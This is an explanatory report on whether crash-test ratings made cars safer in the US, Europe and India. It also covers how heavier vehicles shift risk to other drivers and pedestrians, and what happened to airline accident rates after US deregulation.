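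None of this tests the formula's boldest assumption, that the proportion of good cars would never have risen without IIHS. The best evidence on this comes from *Do Vehicle Crash Tests Save Lives?* (2014), which studied American head-on collisions from 1991 to 2011 that killed at least one driver. It tested whether a driver's chance of dying depended on when the manufacturer had last redesigned the car, after controlling for the driver's age, drunkenness and seat belt use, and the car's weight, make and airbags.

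Carmakers knew that the 1995 test was coming, and they redesigned unusually many models that year. A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because the models they hurried to redesign might have differed from the rest. The study therefore replaced each model's real redesign date with one predicted from its usual cycle. Among cars redesigned before 1995, newer designs were no safer than older ones. After 1995, the risk of death fell with each later redesign year. This improvement reduced driver deaths in head-on collisions by about 10% over the period, a fifth of the total fall.

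This break in the trend, just as the ratings began, suggests that IIHS was right to assume little progress without the test, at least for frontal crashes. But anything else that changed car design around 1995 could also have contributed. The 10% figure also looks smaller than the effects IIHS reports for its moderate overlap test, although the two studies cover different sets of crashes.

The ratings probably saved many lives, but fewer than 48,352. As a rough check, halving every effectiveness figure in the IIHS calculation would still leave over 17,000 lives saved. Some errors lowered the total. IIHS left out deaths where nobody recorded belt use. From the 2008 model year on, it also counted only cars with side airbags, so it may have missed lives that its side test saved by encouraging carmakers to install the airbags before the legal deadline.

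### Designing to the test

When IIHS introduced the driver-side small overlap test in 2012, the average car scored about 2 on a scale where 1 is poor and 4 is good. Manufacturers redesigned the structure of 97 models, and by 2016 three-quarters of cars had a good grade. IIHS suspected that carmakers had strengthened only the side it was testing, confirmed this by crashing a small sample of cars on the passenger side, and began to rate that side in 2017. Liu and colleagues found that the cars IIHS rated that year averaged 3.4 on the driver's side and 2.3 on the passenger side.

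One reason to start with the driver's side is that every moving car has a driver, while many have no front passenger. But carmakers had several years to apply the same fix to the passenger side, and on many cars they waited until IIHS tested that side.

The measurements behind the grades show the same pattern. In the side test, IIHS grades a car's structure by where the pillar between the front and rear doors ends up after the impact. Two cars whose results differ by a millimetre can earn different grades if a limit falls between them, and a carmaker gains nothing in the ratings by doing better than the highest grade requires. Liu and colleagues found that many cars landed just inside the limits, both for the pillar and for the compression of the dummy's ribs. By 2015 the cars had clustered around the limit for the highest grade.

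In data on driver deaths from 2005 to 2017, newer vehicle designs were safer than older ones. But after Liu and colleagues accounted for the detailed results of the moderate overlap and side tests, they found no statistical sign that newer designs had improved in any other way. That fits the view that testing drove the progress, but it also means that dangers no one tests for may get little attention.

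Broad grades also hide safety differences between cars with the same grade from buyers. Liu and colleagues used crash measurements and death records to construct a precise safety score for each car, then simulated what Americans would have bought if they had seen it. In the simulation, deaths fell by 7.4%, or about 1,850 a year. The simulation keeps the cars unchanged, but carmakers might respond to a precise score by doing less to improve safety. Under broad grades, a carmaker has a strong reason to slightly improve a car that just misses a good grade, and a continuous scale would weaken that reason. But it would also reward improvements beyond the threshold for a good grade, and the three economists conclude that carmakers would have to cut back a great deal on safety to cancel the gain.

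### When every car gets top marks

By 2004 the cars that NHTSA tested averaged between 4.3 and 4.6 stars, depending on the seat and the type of crash. GAO concluded that NCAP had led carmakers to build safer cars but now gave them little incentive to improve further. NHTSA was also raising the speed of the legally required frontal test to 35 miles per hour, the same as the rating test, so a level of protection that had once distinguished some cars was becoming compulsory.

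NHTSA made the ratings stricter in 2011 by adding injury measures, tightening the limits, introducing a smaller dummy and adding a test that crashes cars sideways into a pole. Scores have since bunched near the top again. The National Consumers League's *NHTSA Delays Updates to the Five-Star Safety Rating Program* calls five stars "a mere participation trophy" because nearly all manufacturers earn four or five.

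IIHS has dealt with the same problem by dropping some tests and replacing others. It ended the roof test in 2022, when virtually every car was earning a good grade, and has since introduced updated versions of its moderate overlap and side tests. It also changes the Top Safety Pick criteria every year, so carmakers have to keep improving their cars to keep the award.

NCAP has moved more slowly. In 2021, Congress required it to cover the protection of pedestrians and other people outside the car. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) took most of its pedestrian test from Europe's rating scheme. The European scheme rates cars on a scale, but NHTSA (2024) proposed to begin with a single pass mark. The agency also decided to add four driver-assistance features, including automatic braking for pedestrians and blind-spot warnings.

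These changes were due to start with 2026 models. In April 2025 a group representing nearly all major carmakers complained that NHTSA had not published the procedures for the pedestrian test, and in September the agency postponed the changes by a year, as Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025) reported. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Delays Implementing Updates to the Five-Star Safety Ratings Program (NCAP)*, the agency itself gave the late procedures as one reason for the delay, and said it also needed time to finish checking the new tests on 2025 models.

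NHTSA released the first pedestrian results on 18 September 2026. *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* names 102 models from 10 manufacturers that passed. A box on each model's ratings page now shows whether it passed or failed, whether the result is pending, or whether the maker has not submitted one. Buyers can't yet use the result to choose between two cars that passed.

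In August 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying a rating for crash-avoidance technology by one year and updated overall star ratings by two, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026). The same proposal would retire two older tests, one for rollovers and one for the danger that side airbags pose to people sitting too close to them. The agency believes both tests have met their original goals, according to TÜV Rheinland's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP); Removal of Dynamic Rollover Resistance Test*. In May NHTSA had also proposed adding automatic braking for reversing cars to the features it recommends, and it later gave the public an extra month to comment, again at the carmakers' request.

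## Crash-test ratings in Europe and India

The United States is rich and has federal safety standards, so it is hard to tell what its crash-test ratings would achieve without help from wealth or law. Europe's ratings, which began in 1997, also had help from both. India's began in 2014, when no law required a car to pass a crash test and about 80% of the cars sold there cost less than $8,000, according to AP's *Global Watchdog Says Indian Cars Fail Safety Test*.

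### Euro NCAP's first results

European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups set up Euro NCAP in 1996 to rate new cars. Its frontal test uses the same layout and speed as IIHS's moderate overlap test, 64 km/h (40 mph). The United Nations' minimum standard, which became part of European law at about the same time, uses the same layout at 56 km/h, so the rating test involves about 31% more energy. In a second test, a barrier on a trolley strikes the driver's door. The top grade was originally four stars.

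On 4 February 1997, Euro NCAP published results for seven small cars. The Ford Fiesta did best, with three stars, and the Rover 100 got one. The Rover's result put off so many buyers that the company soon withdrew the car from sale, according to What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests*.

Carmakers attacked the tests. They said that cars would have to be built like battering rams to pass, according to The AA's *20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017), and that no car could ever get four stars. Five months later, the Volvo S40 got four stars. Euro NCAP (1997) reported that it was the only one of 13 family cars to do so, although it did badly in the pedestrian tests.

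The S40 proved the carmakers wrong about what was possible, but Volvo can't have built it in response to results published that February, because a new car takes years to design. Renault is a better example of a company changing its cars because of a rating. It was disappointed when its Laguna got only three stars, and it made safety a priority for later models, according to the car magazine Evo. Euro NCAP then added a fifth star, and in June 2001 a new Laguna became the first car to earn it. Sceptics suggested that five stars were out of reach for very small cars, until the Renault Modus got them in 2004. By then, several carmakers were advertising their stars, according to the European Commission.

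The new legal tests probably account for some of this improvement but can't account for all of it, because a car that barely met the law would probably have earned one star or none.

### How better-rated cars did in real crashes

Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, used Swedish police reports of collisions between two cars from 1994 to early 2000. Like Farmer's American study, theirs compared the two drivers in the same collision. For each group of cars they calculated:

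**relative risk = (both drivers hurt + only this driver hurt) / (both drivers hurt + only the other driver hurt)**

127 drivers of three-star cars were severely injured or killed, compared with 208 drivers of the cars they collided with. The ratio was therefore (68 + 59) / (68 + 140), or 0.61.

| Euro NCAP stars | Collisions with a severe or fatal injury | Relative risk | Relative risk with the effect of weight removed |
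|---|---|---|---|
| Not rated | 1,227 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Two | 226 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Three | 267 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Four | 59 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Lie and Tingvall concluded that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating. Part of the difference was due to weight, since the three-star cars were on average 190 kg heavier than the two-star cars. In a collision, the heavier car slows less abruptly and the lighter one more abruptly, so part of the benefit came from putting the other driver at greater risk. After adjusting for weight, the gap between two and three stars falls from 34% to 16%. A line fitted to the adjusted figures shows risk falling by about 12% per star.

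The ratings made no clear difference to minor injuries. Only 20 drivers of rated cars had died, too few to study deaths separately. *Comparison of Euro NCAP test results with Folksam car model safety ratings* (Lie, Kullgren and Tingvall, 2005) later found a smaller benefit, 7% per star, for death and long-term disability combined.

*Quality Criteria for the Safety Assessment of Cars Based on Real-World Crashes* (Newstead, Delaney and colleagues, 2006) used far more crashes, taken from police records in Britain, France and Germany. It adjusted for factors including the driver's age and sex and the speed limit. In German crashes where somebody was hurt, after a further adjustment for the car's weight, drivers of two-star cars had a 12.2% risk of serious injury or death. The risk was 11.9% in three-star cars, which is not a meaningful difference, and 10.1% in four-star cars.

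Cars with the same number of stars often differed considerably in real-world safety, so the stars were a poor guide for choosing between two specific models. In Australia and New Zealand, the researchers found no link between stars and injuries and could not determine why.

These studies test whether cars with good ratings protect people better in real crashes. They can't show how much Euro NCAP changed what carmakers built, and Lie and Tingvall warned that companies with high safety standards would tend to do well in the tests anyway.

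### Harder tests every three years

Euro NCAP now revises its tests every three years, so carmakers know roughly when the next revision will come and can fit it into their usual redesigns. A car's rating normally lapses after six or seven years, according to The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026*. A car must reach a minimum score in every area to get five stars, so a strong cabin can't fully make up for poor brakes.

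The 2026 revision is the largest since 2009. Euro NCAP (2025) divided the rating into four stages, each scored out of 100:

- **Safe driving:** Cars earn points for tracking the driver's eyes and head, and for having physical buttons for common controls. Testers also check on public roads whether the car reads speed limits correctly.
- **Crash avoidance:** Automatic braking faces more situations involving motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians. Cars can also earn points for catching a driver who presses the accelerator instead of the brake.
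- **Crash protection:** Sled tests and computer simulations cover a wider range of body sizes and ages.
- **Post-crash safety:** Electric door handles must still work after a crash, and electric cars must isolate their high-voltage battery.

The speed-limit check goes further than the law. European rules have required speed assistance on new types of vehicle since 2022, but its value depends on whether the car has the right limit, as the European Transport Safety Council's *Euro NCAP* (2026) points out. In road trials of 2,000 km each, the BMW iX3 correctly identified 86% of speed-sign changes and the Zeekr 7GT, a Chinese electric car, identified 79%. They were the first two cars rated under the new rating rules, and both got five stars, according to Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026).

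### Zero stars in India

Global NCAP, a British charity that supports car-safety rating schemes worldwide, published the first independent crash tests of Indian cars in January 2014. It tested five small models that made up about 20% of the country's new-car sales, including the best-selling Maruti Suzuki Alto 800. All five got zero stars at 64 km/h. It also ran the UN's minimum test at 56 km/h, and only the Ford Figo passed, because the dummy's head narrowly missed the steering wheel.

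Carmakers already knew how to build safer cars. The head of an Indian road-safety institute observed in Global NCAP's *Crash Tests Show India’s Cars Are Unsafe* that many cars India exported met the UN standard. That November the Datsun GO, a new Nissan model, also got zero stars. Three of Nissan's American models had qualified that year for IIHS's highest award when fitted with optional crash-prevention systems, according to IIHS's *Global NCAP tests show how cars sold in India fall short* (2014).

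Carmakers replied that India was a market for cheap cars. They argued that safety equipment had to stay optional to keep starting prices low, as Autocar's *Renault, Hyundai, Mahindra and Maruti Suzuki models get zero star NCAP ratings* reported. A Maruti executive implied that the company would improve the Swift, another zero-star car, only if the government required it to, according to RushLane's *Maruti Suzuki to offer airbags and ABS as standard, only if government*.

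Buyers had had little chance to show what they would pay for an airbag. A commentator for the broadcaster NDTV said each one cost $50 to $150, but complained that carmakers offered airbags only on their most expensive versions, along with features like sunroofs and leather seats. Someone who turned down that package might still have paid for the airbags alone. When Volkswagen made two airbags and anti-lock brakes standard on the Polo, it raised the price by 2.7%, which would be about $216 on an $8,000 car. Toyota made airbags standard across its Indian range and reported eight months later that sales had risen by 19%. That is encouraging, but sales might have grown for other reasons.

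### Which improvements came before the law

Most of the dates below come from Global NCAP's *SAFERCARSFORINDIA TIMELINE*. The dates for the crash standards come from the Ministry of Road Transport and Highways' *Safety Compliance of New Vehicles* (2021).

| Date | Cars and ratings | Law |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Five popular models get zero stars; Volkswagen drops the Polo without airbags | No crash test required |
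| November 2014 | Datsun GO and Maruti Swift get zero stars; Toyota promises airbags in every car | Government confirms plans for its own rating scheme |
| March 2015 | Nissan agrees to better steel and front airbags for the GO | |
| April–September 2015 | | Government sets dates for compulsory crash tests |
| May 2016 | Five more models get zero stars, including the Renault Kwid | |
| October 2017 | | Front and side crash tests compulsory for new models |
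| December 2018 | Tata Nexon gets the first five stars | |
| July 2019 | | Driver's airbag compulsory |
| October 2019 | | Crash tests compulsory for all models |
| December 2021 | | Front passenger airbag compulsory for all models |
| December 2022 | Three Maruti models get one star | |
| September 2023 | | Government drops a plan to require six airbags |
| December 2023 | First ratings from Bharat NCAP, the government's scheme | |

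Volkswagen, Toyota and Nissan all acted or promised to act before the government had set any dates. Bad publicity seems to have been enough, although by late 2014 they could see that regulation was likely. The Polo was the easiest to fix because its body had held together in the crash, and adding airbags took it from zero stars to four. The GO's body was so weak that Global NCAP thought airbags would be pointless without a stronger structure.

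Other companies waited, apparently for the law to require safer cars. All three versions of the Kwid that Global NCAP tested in 2016 got zero stars, including one with airbags. WardsAuto reported that the four companies whose cars failed that year said their models met the existing rules and that they would upgrade them when the 2017 standards took effect.

Renault had earned Europe's first five-star rating 15 years earlier, so it knew how to build a safe car. But the Kwid cost about £3,000, around half the price of Britain's cheapest new car, and Indian law did not yet require a safer one. In 2017 the basic version of Renault's Duster got zero stars. Renault asked Global NCAP to test a version with a driver's airbag, which got three. The Duster sold in Latin America had four because its airbag was larger than the one Renault fitted in India.

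The Duster also shows how a carmaker can get a better headline by asking for a second test. Global NCAP guards against this by testing the cheapest version first. Retesting is fair when every buyer gets the improved car, as with the Polo once Volkswagen had withdrawn the version without airbags. But the three-star rating for one version of the Duster gave buyers of the basic model no information about their own cars.

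### Above the legal minimum

India's compulsory frontal crash test is run at 56 km/h (Ministry of Heavy Industries, 2023), so a car can pass it and still do badly in Global NCAP's ratings. In December 2022, Global NCAP gave the Maruti Swift, Ignis and S-Presso one star each, though all three were legal and sold well. It had made its tests harder that July, and the Swift and Ignis scored poorly partly because electronic stability control was not standard and they did not meet a UN pedestrian standard.

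Maruti's chairman, R. C. Bhargava, objected in Autocar Professional's *Maruti Suzuki's RC Bhargava raises concerns over Global NCAP tests* (2022) that better ratings would not reduce the number of accidents. Crash protection is meant to keep people alive in accidents, and he was largely right that it does not prevent them. He also said that airbag makers and other suppliers largely funded the ratings. Global NCAP called this false, and had earlier named Bloomberg Philanthropies and the FIA Foundation, a road-safety charity, as its main funders.

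Maruti's stronger point was that India's crash rules now matched Europe's. If so, the law no longer explains why some popular Indian cars scored so badly while European carmakers treated five stars as the goal for new models. Lower incomes probably explain part of the difference, along with buyers caring less about safety or knowing less about the ratings. Yet Tata and Mahindra were selling highly rated cars in the same market. By October 2022 the five top-scoring models had together sold more than 900,000 cars, though that total doesn't show how many buyers chose them for their ratings.

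In India, ratings persuaded some carmakers to improve their cars without a legal minimum, but left others free to sell cars that collapsed at 56 km/h. The legal minimum dealt with the worst cars, and ratings gave companies a reason to exceed it. Autocar India's *Better crash safety, whose call is it?* (2016) had predicted that a company competing on price would supply what customers care about and otherwise meet the enforced minimum.

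It is much less clear how many lives this has saved in India. The evidence is mainly laboratory results and equipment lists, not comparisons of real crashes like those researchers made in Sweden and Germany. Stronger car cabins also don't protect the many people killed on Indian roads while on foot or on motorcycles.

The Indian government announced Bharat NCAP in 2014, and the first ratings came nine years later, with five stars for two Tata models, the Safari and the Harrier. The scheme will assess cars against a revised standard from 1 October 2027, under the Ministry of Road Transport and Highways' *Central Motor Vehicles (Tenth Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026).

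## Heavier vehicles and the people outside them

Most crash-test ratings measure how well a car protects the people inside it. From 2001 to 2021, annual deaths among people in American passenger vehicles fell by 18%, from 32,043 to 26,325, according to NHTSA. Pedestrian deaths rose by 51% over the same period, from 4,901 to 7,388. Carmakers competed for buyers throughout, but pedestrians had no say in which vehicles those buyers chose. Some buyers chose heavier vehicles for protection, but the extra weight made those vehicles more dangerous to whatever they hit, including people in smaller cars.

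### How weight shifts risk to the other driver

When two vehicles collide, each pushes on the other with equal force, so the lighter one undergoes the larger change in speed. If they meet head-on and stick together:

**change in one vehicle's speed = closing speed × other vehicle's weight / combined weight**

Suppose a 3,000-pound car, about the weight of a Toyota Corolla, collides head-on with a 5,000-pound pickup, about the weight of a large Ford F-150, and each is travelling at 30 miles per hour. Their closing speed is 60 miles per hour, so the car's speed changes by 37.5 and the pickup's by 22.5. If the pickup were another Corolla, each car's speed would change by 30. The pickup's extra weight therefore reduces its own driver's change in speed by 7.5 miles per hour and increases the other driver's by the same amount.

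In *Pounds that Kill*, Anderson and Auffhammer (2011) measured the effect on deaths using police reports from eight states on 4.8 million vehicles in two-vehicle collisions. They found that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raised the chance of a death in the struck vehicle by 47%. The published version (2014) gives a range of 40% to 50%. An extra 1,000 pounds is not unusual. In Access Magazine, the two economists compare it to the weight the Honda Civic had gained since 1981.

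Anderson and Auffhammer tested whether heavy vehicles kill more people only because aggressive drivers buy them. They found that crashes between two heavy vehicles were no deadlier than crashes between two light ones. They also used the number of people in the striking vehicle to estimate the effect of weight, since passengers add weight without changing the model, and got a similar result. Being hit by a light truck (a pickup, SUV or minivan) raised the risk of death by 40% beyond the effect of its weight. Stiff frames and high fronts may explain this extra risk, but the economists could not rule out more aggressive driving as the cause.

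Duong and Scott found a smaller effect in Texas, where 1,000 extra pounds raised the risk by 31%. They studied vehicles from model years 2015 to 2019, whereas the average vehicle in the older data dated from 1992. They suggest that safer cars may account for the difference. The gap is wider in absolute terms, since the extra weight caused a death in about 11 more of every 10,000 struck vehicles in the older data and about three more in Texas. Part of that gap may arise because states differ in which minor crashes the police record.

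### The weight race

Duong and Scott call the result a prisoners' dilemma, where each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. This table illustrates it with invented numbers. Each cell gives driver A's risk of death, then driver B's.

| Illustration | B buys a light vehicle | B buys a heavy vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| **A buys a light vehicle** | 10, 10 | 16, 6 |
| **A buys a heavy vehicle** | 6, 16 | 10, 10 |

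Each driver is safer in a heavy vehicle, whatever the other drives. If both buy one, each faces the same risk as when both drove light vehicles, but they pay for more steel and fuel. Anderson and Auffhammer likewise think that the main cost of the race to heavier vehicles is the expense of the vehicles themselves, and that total deaths may change little.

The economist Michelle White (2002) described the race somewhat differently in *The “Arms Race” on American Roads*, using an imagined town with ten two-vehicle crashes a year. A crash costs $15 if both vehicles are light, $10 if both are heavy and $25 if they differ. The yearly total is $150 when every vehicle is light, peaks at $190 when 40% are heavy, and falls to $100 when all of them are. In this example the drivers end up safer, but only after a dangerous transition, and only if everyone can afford a heavy vehicle. Pedestrians and cyclists,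 whom White compares to ultra-light vehicles, can never match the weight of the others.

White also used crashes from the late 1990s to estimate the effects on real roads. For every fatal crash that pickups and vans prevented among their own occupants, they caused about 2.6 among people in smaller vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. SUVs appeared to prevent more fatal crashes than they caused, but White's sample of two-vehicle SUV crashes included only 16 that killed someone in the SUV. The published version, White (2004), estimates 34 to 93 additional deaths among other road users for each million light trucks that replace cars.

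Researchers disagree about whether a heavier fleet is safer overall. In a 1989 study that White reviews, Crandall and Graham argued that fuel-economy rules had led carmakers to build lighter cars and so caused 2,200 to 3,900 extra deaths over ten years. Anderson and Auffhammer cite later studies, beginning with Robertson's in 1991, that conflict on whether more weight meant more or fewer deaths, though all found a fairly modest effect. Many of these studies compared average vehicle weight with total deaths over time. White warns that seat belts and airbags spread in the same years, so this method can make heavy vehicles appear to have saved lives that the belts and airbags saved. Even if the fleet as a whole became safer, the people in its lightest vehicles could be in more danger.

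Some heavy vehicles did not even protect their buyers. In 2003, people in SUVs were nearly 11% more likely to die than people in cars, according to federal data reported by Automotive Fleet (2004). Public Citizen, a consumer group, blamed rollovers. Those figures predate the federal requirement for electronic stability control, so they may not describe newer SUVs. But they suggest that buyers can respond to how safe a vehicle looks as well as how safe it is.

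### Ratings that leave out weight

Carmakers can't earn more stars in American frontal crash ratings by adding weight, because hitting the test's fixed barrier is roughly equivalent to hitting another car of the same weight. A small car with five stars may therefore protect its driver less well on the road than a large one with four. For this reason, NHTSA tells buyers to compare overall scores only between vehicles of the same class whose weights are within 250 pounds of each other.

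Duong and Scott simulated a rating that did count weight. They compared how much 1,000 pounds and a Top Safety Pick award each changed the risk of death, then used that comparison and their estimate that an award raises demand by 11% to predict how buyers would respond. Under the new rating, an extra 1,000 pounds would raise demand for a model by about 20%, on top of the appeal that weight already has. Because the rating would compare each vehicle with the average one on the road, buyers would also choose vehicles about 7 pounds heavier for every 100 pounds that the average rose.

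The size of this effect is uncertain. Duong and Scott report that the award reduces the risk of death by 160%, which is impossible because a reduction can't exceed 100%. The calculation behind the 20% figure uses a reduction of about 16%, so one of the two numbers may have a misplaced decimal point. If 160% were correct, the same calculation would give extra demand of only about 2%. The 7-pound figure comes from a separate model that cannot predict impossible risks and also gives extra demand of 20% to 23%.

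Leaving weight out of the ratings prevents only a small part of the harm, even by Duong and Scott's figures. They estimate that the new rating would cost other drivers about $213 million a year in added deaths. Anderson and Auffhammer put the total accident costs that drivers impose on others at $136 billion a year. Buyers can see that a vehicle is large without a rating, so the weight race can continue.

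### Pedestrian deaths

US pedestrian deaths rose from about 5,500 in 2015 to a peak of 7,593 in 2022, then fell to 7,080 in 2024, according to federal figures in *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026), a report for state road-safety offices. State records, which usually show slightly more deaths than the federal count, suggest that 6,732 pedestrians died in 2025. That would be 7% fewer than in 2024 and the third fall in a row, but 5% more than in 2019.

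Larger vehicles are only one possible cause of the earlier rise. In 2024, 77% of the deaths happened after dark and 62% where there was no sidewalk. But the share without a sidewalk was about the same in 2015, so missing sidewalks don't explain why deaths increased. The share of recorded pedestrian crashes that killed the pedestrian changed more, rising from 4% in 2015 to 10% in 2024. Jackson and colleagues suggest that larger vehicles and more crashes on fast rural roads may be responsible. Their figures also imply that the number of recorded pedestrian crashes fell by about half, so the share may have risen partly because fewer minor crashes were recorded.

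Changes in vehicles also can't explain much of the recent 7% drop in deaths. Duong and Scott estimate that Americans replace only about 5.6% of their vehicles each year, which is too slow to account for a drop that large.

Among pedestrians killed in 2024 by a vehicle of known type, light trucks struck half and cars struck 41%. Those shares don't account for how many of each were on the road or how far people drove them, so they don't show that light trucks are more dangerous. Studies of individual crashes are more informative, and they suggest that the height and shape of a vehicle's front affect the danger to pedestrians.

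A vehicle's weight makes little difference to a pedestrian it hits, because every vehicle is so much heavier than a person. The formula above gives a 170-pound pedestrian a change in speed equal to about 95% of the vehicle's speed for a 3,000-pound car and 97% for a 5,000-pound pickup. But the shape of the vehicle's front does matter. A low, sloping front hits the legs, and the person tends to wrap around the hood. A high front is more likely to strike the chest and throw the person to the ground, as IIHS (2023) explained in comments to NHTSA.

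IIHS researchers found that vehicles with tall, blunt fronts were about 44% more likely to kill a pedestrian they hit than vehicles with low, sloping ones. Among vehicles with hoods 30 to 40 inches high, a blunt front raised the risk by 26% compared with a sloped one, according to Autobody News' *Taller Vehicles Pose Higher Pedestrian Fatality Risk, Study Finds*. IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* describes a separate study of 202 crashes. It estimated that at 27 miles per hour, a car of median height had a 30% chance of seriously injuring a pedestrian, while a pickup of median height, whose front was 13 inches higher, had a 62% chance. Deaths followed the same pattern, but that result could have been due to chance.

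Carmakers could therefore make large vehicles less deadly to pedestrians by reshaping the front, without making them much lighter. Buyers would lose little protection from this change, but they wouldn't gain any either.

### Pedestrian tests in Europe and the United States

Europe's ratings have covered pedestrians since at least 1997, when the four-star Volvo S40 did badly in that part of the tests. In May 2023, NHTSA was still only proposing pedestrian tests, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Feds Take Baby Step Towards Maybe, Possibly Improving the Car Safety Rating* (2023). It later delayed their start until the 2027 model year. Between 1997 and 2023, it added a rollover rating and a test that crashes cars sideways into a pole, both for the safety of the people inside.

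NHTSA's tests simulate a car hitting a pedestrian from the side at 25 miles per hour. Testers launch model heads of adult and child weight at the hood and windscreen, and model legs at the bumper and the front edge of the hood. A car can earn up to 36 points, half of them for the head tests, and needs at least 21.6 to pass. Manufacturers submit their own results, and NHTSA checks a selection of vehicles. IIHS objected that the tests don't measure the danger of being thrown to the ground, which is greatest with vehicles that have tall front ends.

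NHTSA expects a simple pass mark to be enough to encourage improvement. Its *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) reports that the share of vehicles with a forward collision warning good enough to earn the agency's checkmark rose from about 6% in 2011 to 92% in 2023. But a collision warning can help the buyer avoid a crash, whereas a softer hood protects only someone else. In Europe, five stars require a minimum score in every area, so a buyer who wants a five-star car for her own protection also pays for some pedestrian protection. In the United States, the pedestrian result doesn't affect the star rating, so a carmaker can ignore it and still advertise five stars.

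### Who bears the cost

Liability law could make drivers pay for the danger their vehicles pose to others. But White found that courts hold drivers to the same standard of care whatever they drive, so a careful driver of a heavy pickup usually owes nothing for the extra harm its weight causes. Even a driver at fault can rarely pay the full cost of a death. When Anderson and Auffhammer wrote, 44 states required $25,000 or less in insurance for each person injured, while the US transport department valued a life at $5.8 million.

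Insurers therefore had little reason to charge more for heavy vehicles. White cites a 2002 report that one large insurer, State Farm, charged the same liability premium for every type of vehicle, and that in Missouri another insurer charged pickup and SUV owners less than car owners.

Buyers and their families bear much of the harm when occupants are hurt, so once ratings made the risk visible, carmakers could win customers by reducing it. Better information would not have the same effect on harm to people outside the car, because carmakers and their customers mostly don't bear it. A buyer who learned exactly how weight affects a crash would have more reason to choose a heavy vehicle, and companies that sold heavy vehicles would gain customers.

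Taxes or legal minimums could change that. Anderson and Auffhammer calculate that a petrol tax of 97 cents a gallon would match the accident costs that drivers impose on others. CBT News reports that NHTSA has proposed requiring carmakers to redesign vehicles, mainly pickups and SUVs that fall short of international standards, to reduce pedestrian injuries. Under such a rule, no carmaker would have to risk losing customers by being the first to lower its hoods.

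## Airline accident rates after US deregulation

Air passengers have no crash-test ratings to help them pick the safer airline, so airlines that face more competition might cut fares and make up the lost revenue by spending less on safety. Congress created something close to an experiment on this in 1978, when it began to end 40 years of federal control over airline routes and fares.

### What the 1978 Act freed

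Before 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal agency, set fares and decided which airlines could fly between states. Oster (2012), in *Airline Safety After Deregulation*, explains that the board rarely let a second airline onto a route and admitted almost no new airlines to scheduled interstate service. It also made airlines keep running unprofitable flights to small towns. The Airline Deregulation Act let airlines choose their own routes and, in stages, their own fares, and it let new airlines enter the industry. The board closed in 1985.

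The Act left the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in charge of safety. McKenzie (1991), an economist who wanted deregulation to go further, wrote in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* that "safety was never deregulated". The legal safety requirements therefore remained, but airlines had long said they exceeded them, and critics feared that fare wars would end that. Rose (1987), in *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*, quotes a typical warning from 1986, that competition "forces many if not all companies to cheat and cut corners". In polls, the share of Americans who thought the government regulated airlines too little rose from 16% to 35% in three years.

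Critics also pointed to near misses, in which two aircraft pass dangerously close to each other. Reported near misses rose from 311 in 1982 to 1,058 in 1987. But reports had fallen by 45% in the two years before 1982, and by 1990 they were down to 456, fewer than in 1978. McKenzie argues that the count depends heavily on whether pilots choose to report. From 1968 to 1971, anyone who reported a near miss was immune from penalties, and reports fell by 83% in the year after the immunity ended. Researchers have mostly relied on accidents instead, because they are much harder to hide.

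### Accidents before and after

Flying became much safer after deregulation. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) cites an estimate by Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins that the risk of death on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86.

In *Deregulation's Impact On Airline Safety*, Oster and Zorn (1987) sorted the established jet airlines' accidents by initial cause to look for signs of corner-cutting. If airlines had skimped on maintenance, more accidents should have started with equipment failures, and if they had trained pilots less or worked them harder, more should have started with pilot errors.

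| What set off the accident | Accidents per million departures, 1970–78 | 1979–85 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure | 1.49 | 0.43 | −71% |
| Seat belt not fastened | 1.49 | 0.68 | −54% |
| Weather | 0.82 | 0.33 | −60% |
| Pilot error | 0.54 | 0.21 | −61% |
| Air traffic control | 0.26 | 0.11 | −58% |
| Ground crew error | 0.23 | 0.11 | −52% |
| Private aircraft nearby | 0.10 | 0.04 | −60% |
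| Other | 0.39 | 0.50 | +28% |
| **All accidents** | **5.28** | **2.42** | **−54%** |

The "other" row includes at most nine accidents from 1984 and 1985 whose causes investigators had not yet determined. Oster and Zorn's rates imply about 28 million departures in 1979–85, so even if equipment failure had caused all nine, the rate of equipment-failure accidents would still have fallen by about half.

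Rose takes the table as a sign that accidents from causes under an airline's control fell fastest. That is true of equipment failure, but accidents from weather fell about as much as those from pilot error. Mark Kennet's study of the complete histories of 42 jet engines at seven airlines provides better evidence on maintenance. After deregulation, the airlines waited longer between repair shop visits, but the engines were no more likely to shut down. The airlines seem to have saved money on maintenance without making flying more dangerous.

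The trend in deaths is less clear than the trend in accidents. At the largest established airlines, passenger deaths per million boardings were 0.36 before deregulation and 0.38 after it. A single disaster, such as the 1979 crash of an American Airlines DC-10 in Chicago that killed 273 people, can dominate this rate. Total accidents are a steadier measure because there are about five or more for every fatal one.

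### The trend test

Flying had been getting safer for decades before 1978. Rose separated any effect of deregulation from that trend with this equation, fitted to data from 1955 to 1986:

**log of accident rate = a + b × year + c × D**

The model estimates the long-term trend in accidents and any jump away from that trend from 1978 on, after deregulation. Accidents per departure fell by 6.4% a year. After deregulation, the rate was slightly below its trend, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The total number of accidents was about 30% below its own trend, a statistically significant difference.

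Rose also fitted the trend to the years 1955 to 1977 alone and extended it forward. In the 1991 update, accident rates after deregulation stayed close to the extended trend. They were slightly above it from 1987 to 1990, but Rose thought four years was too short a period to tell whether that was bad luck or a real increase in danger.

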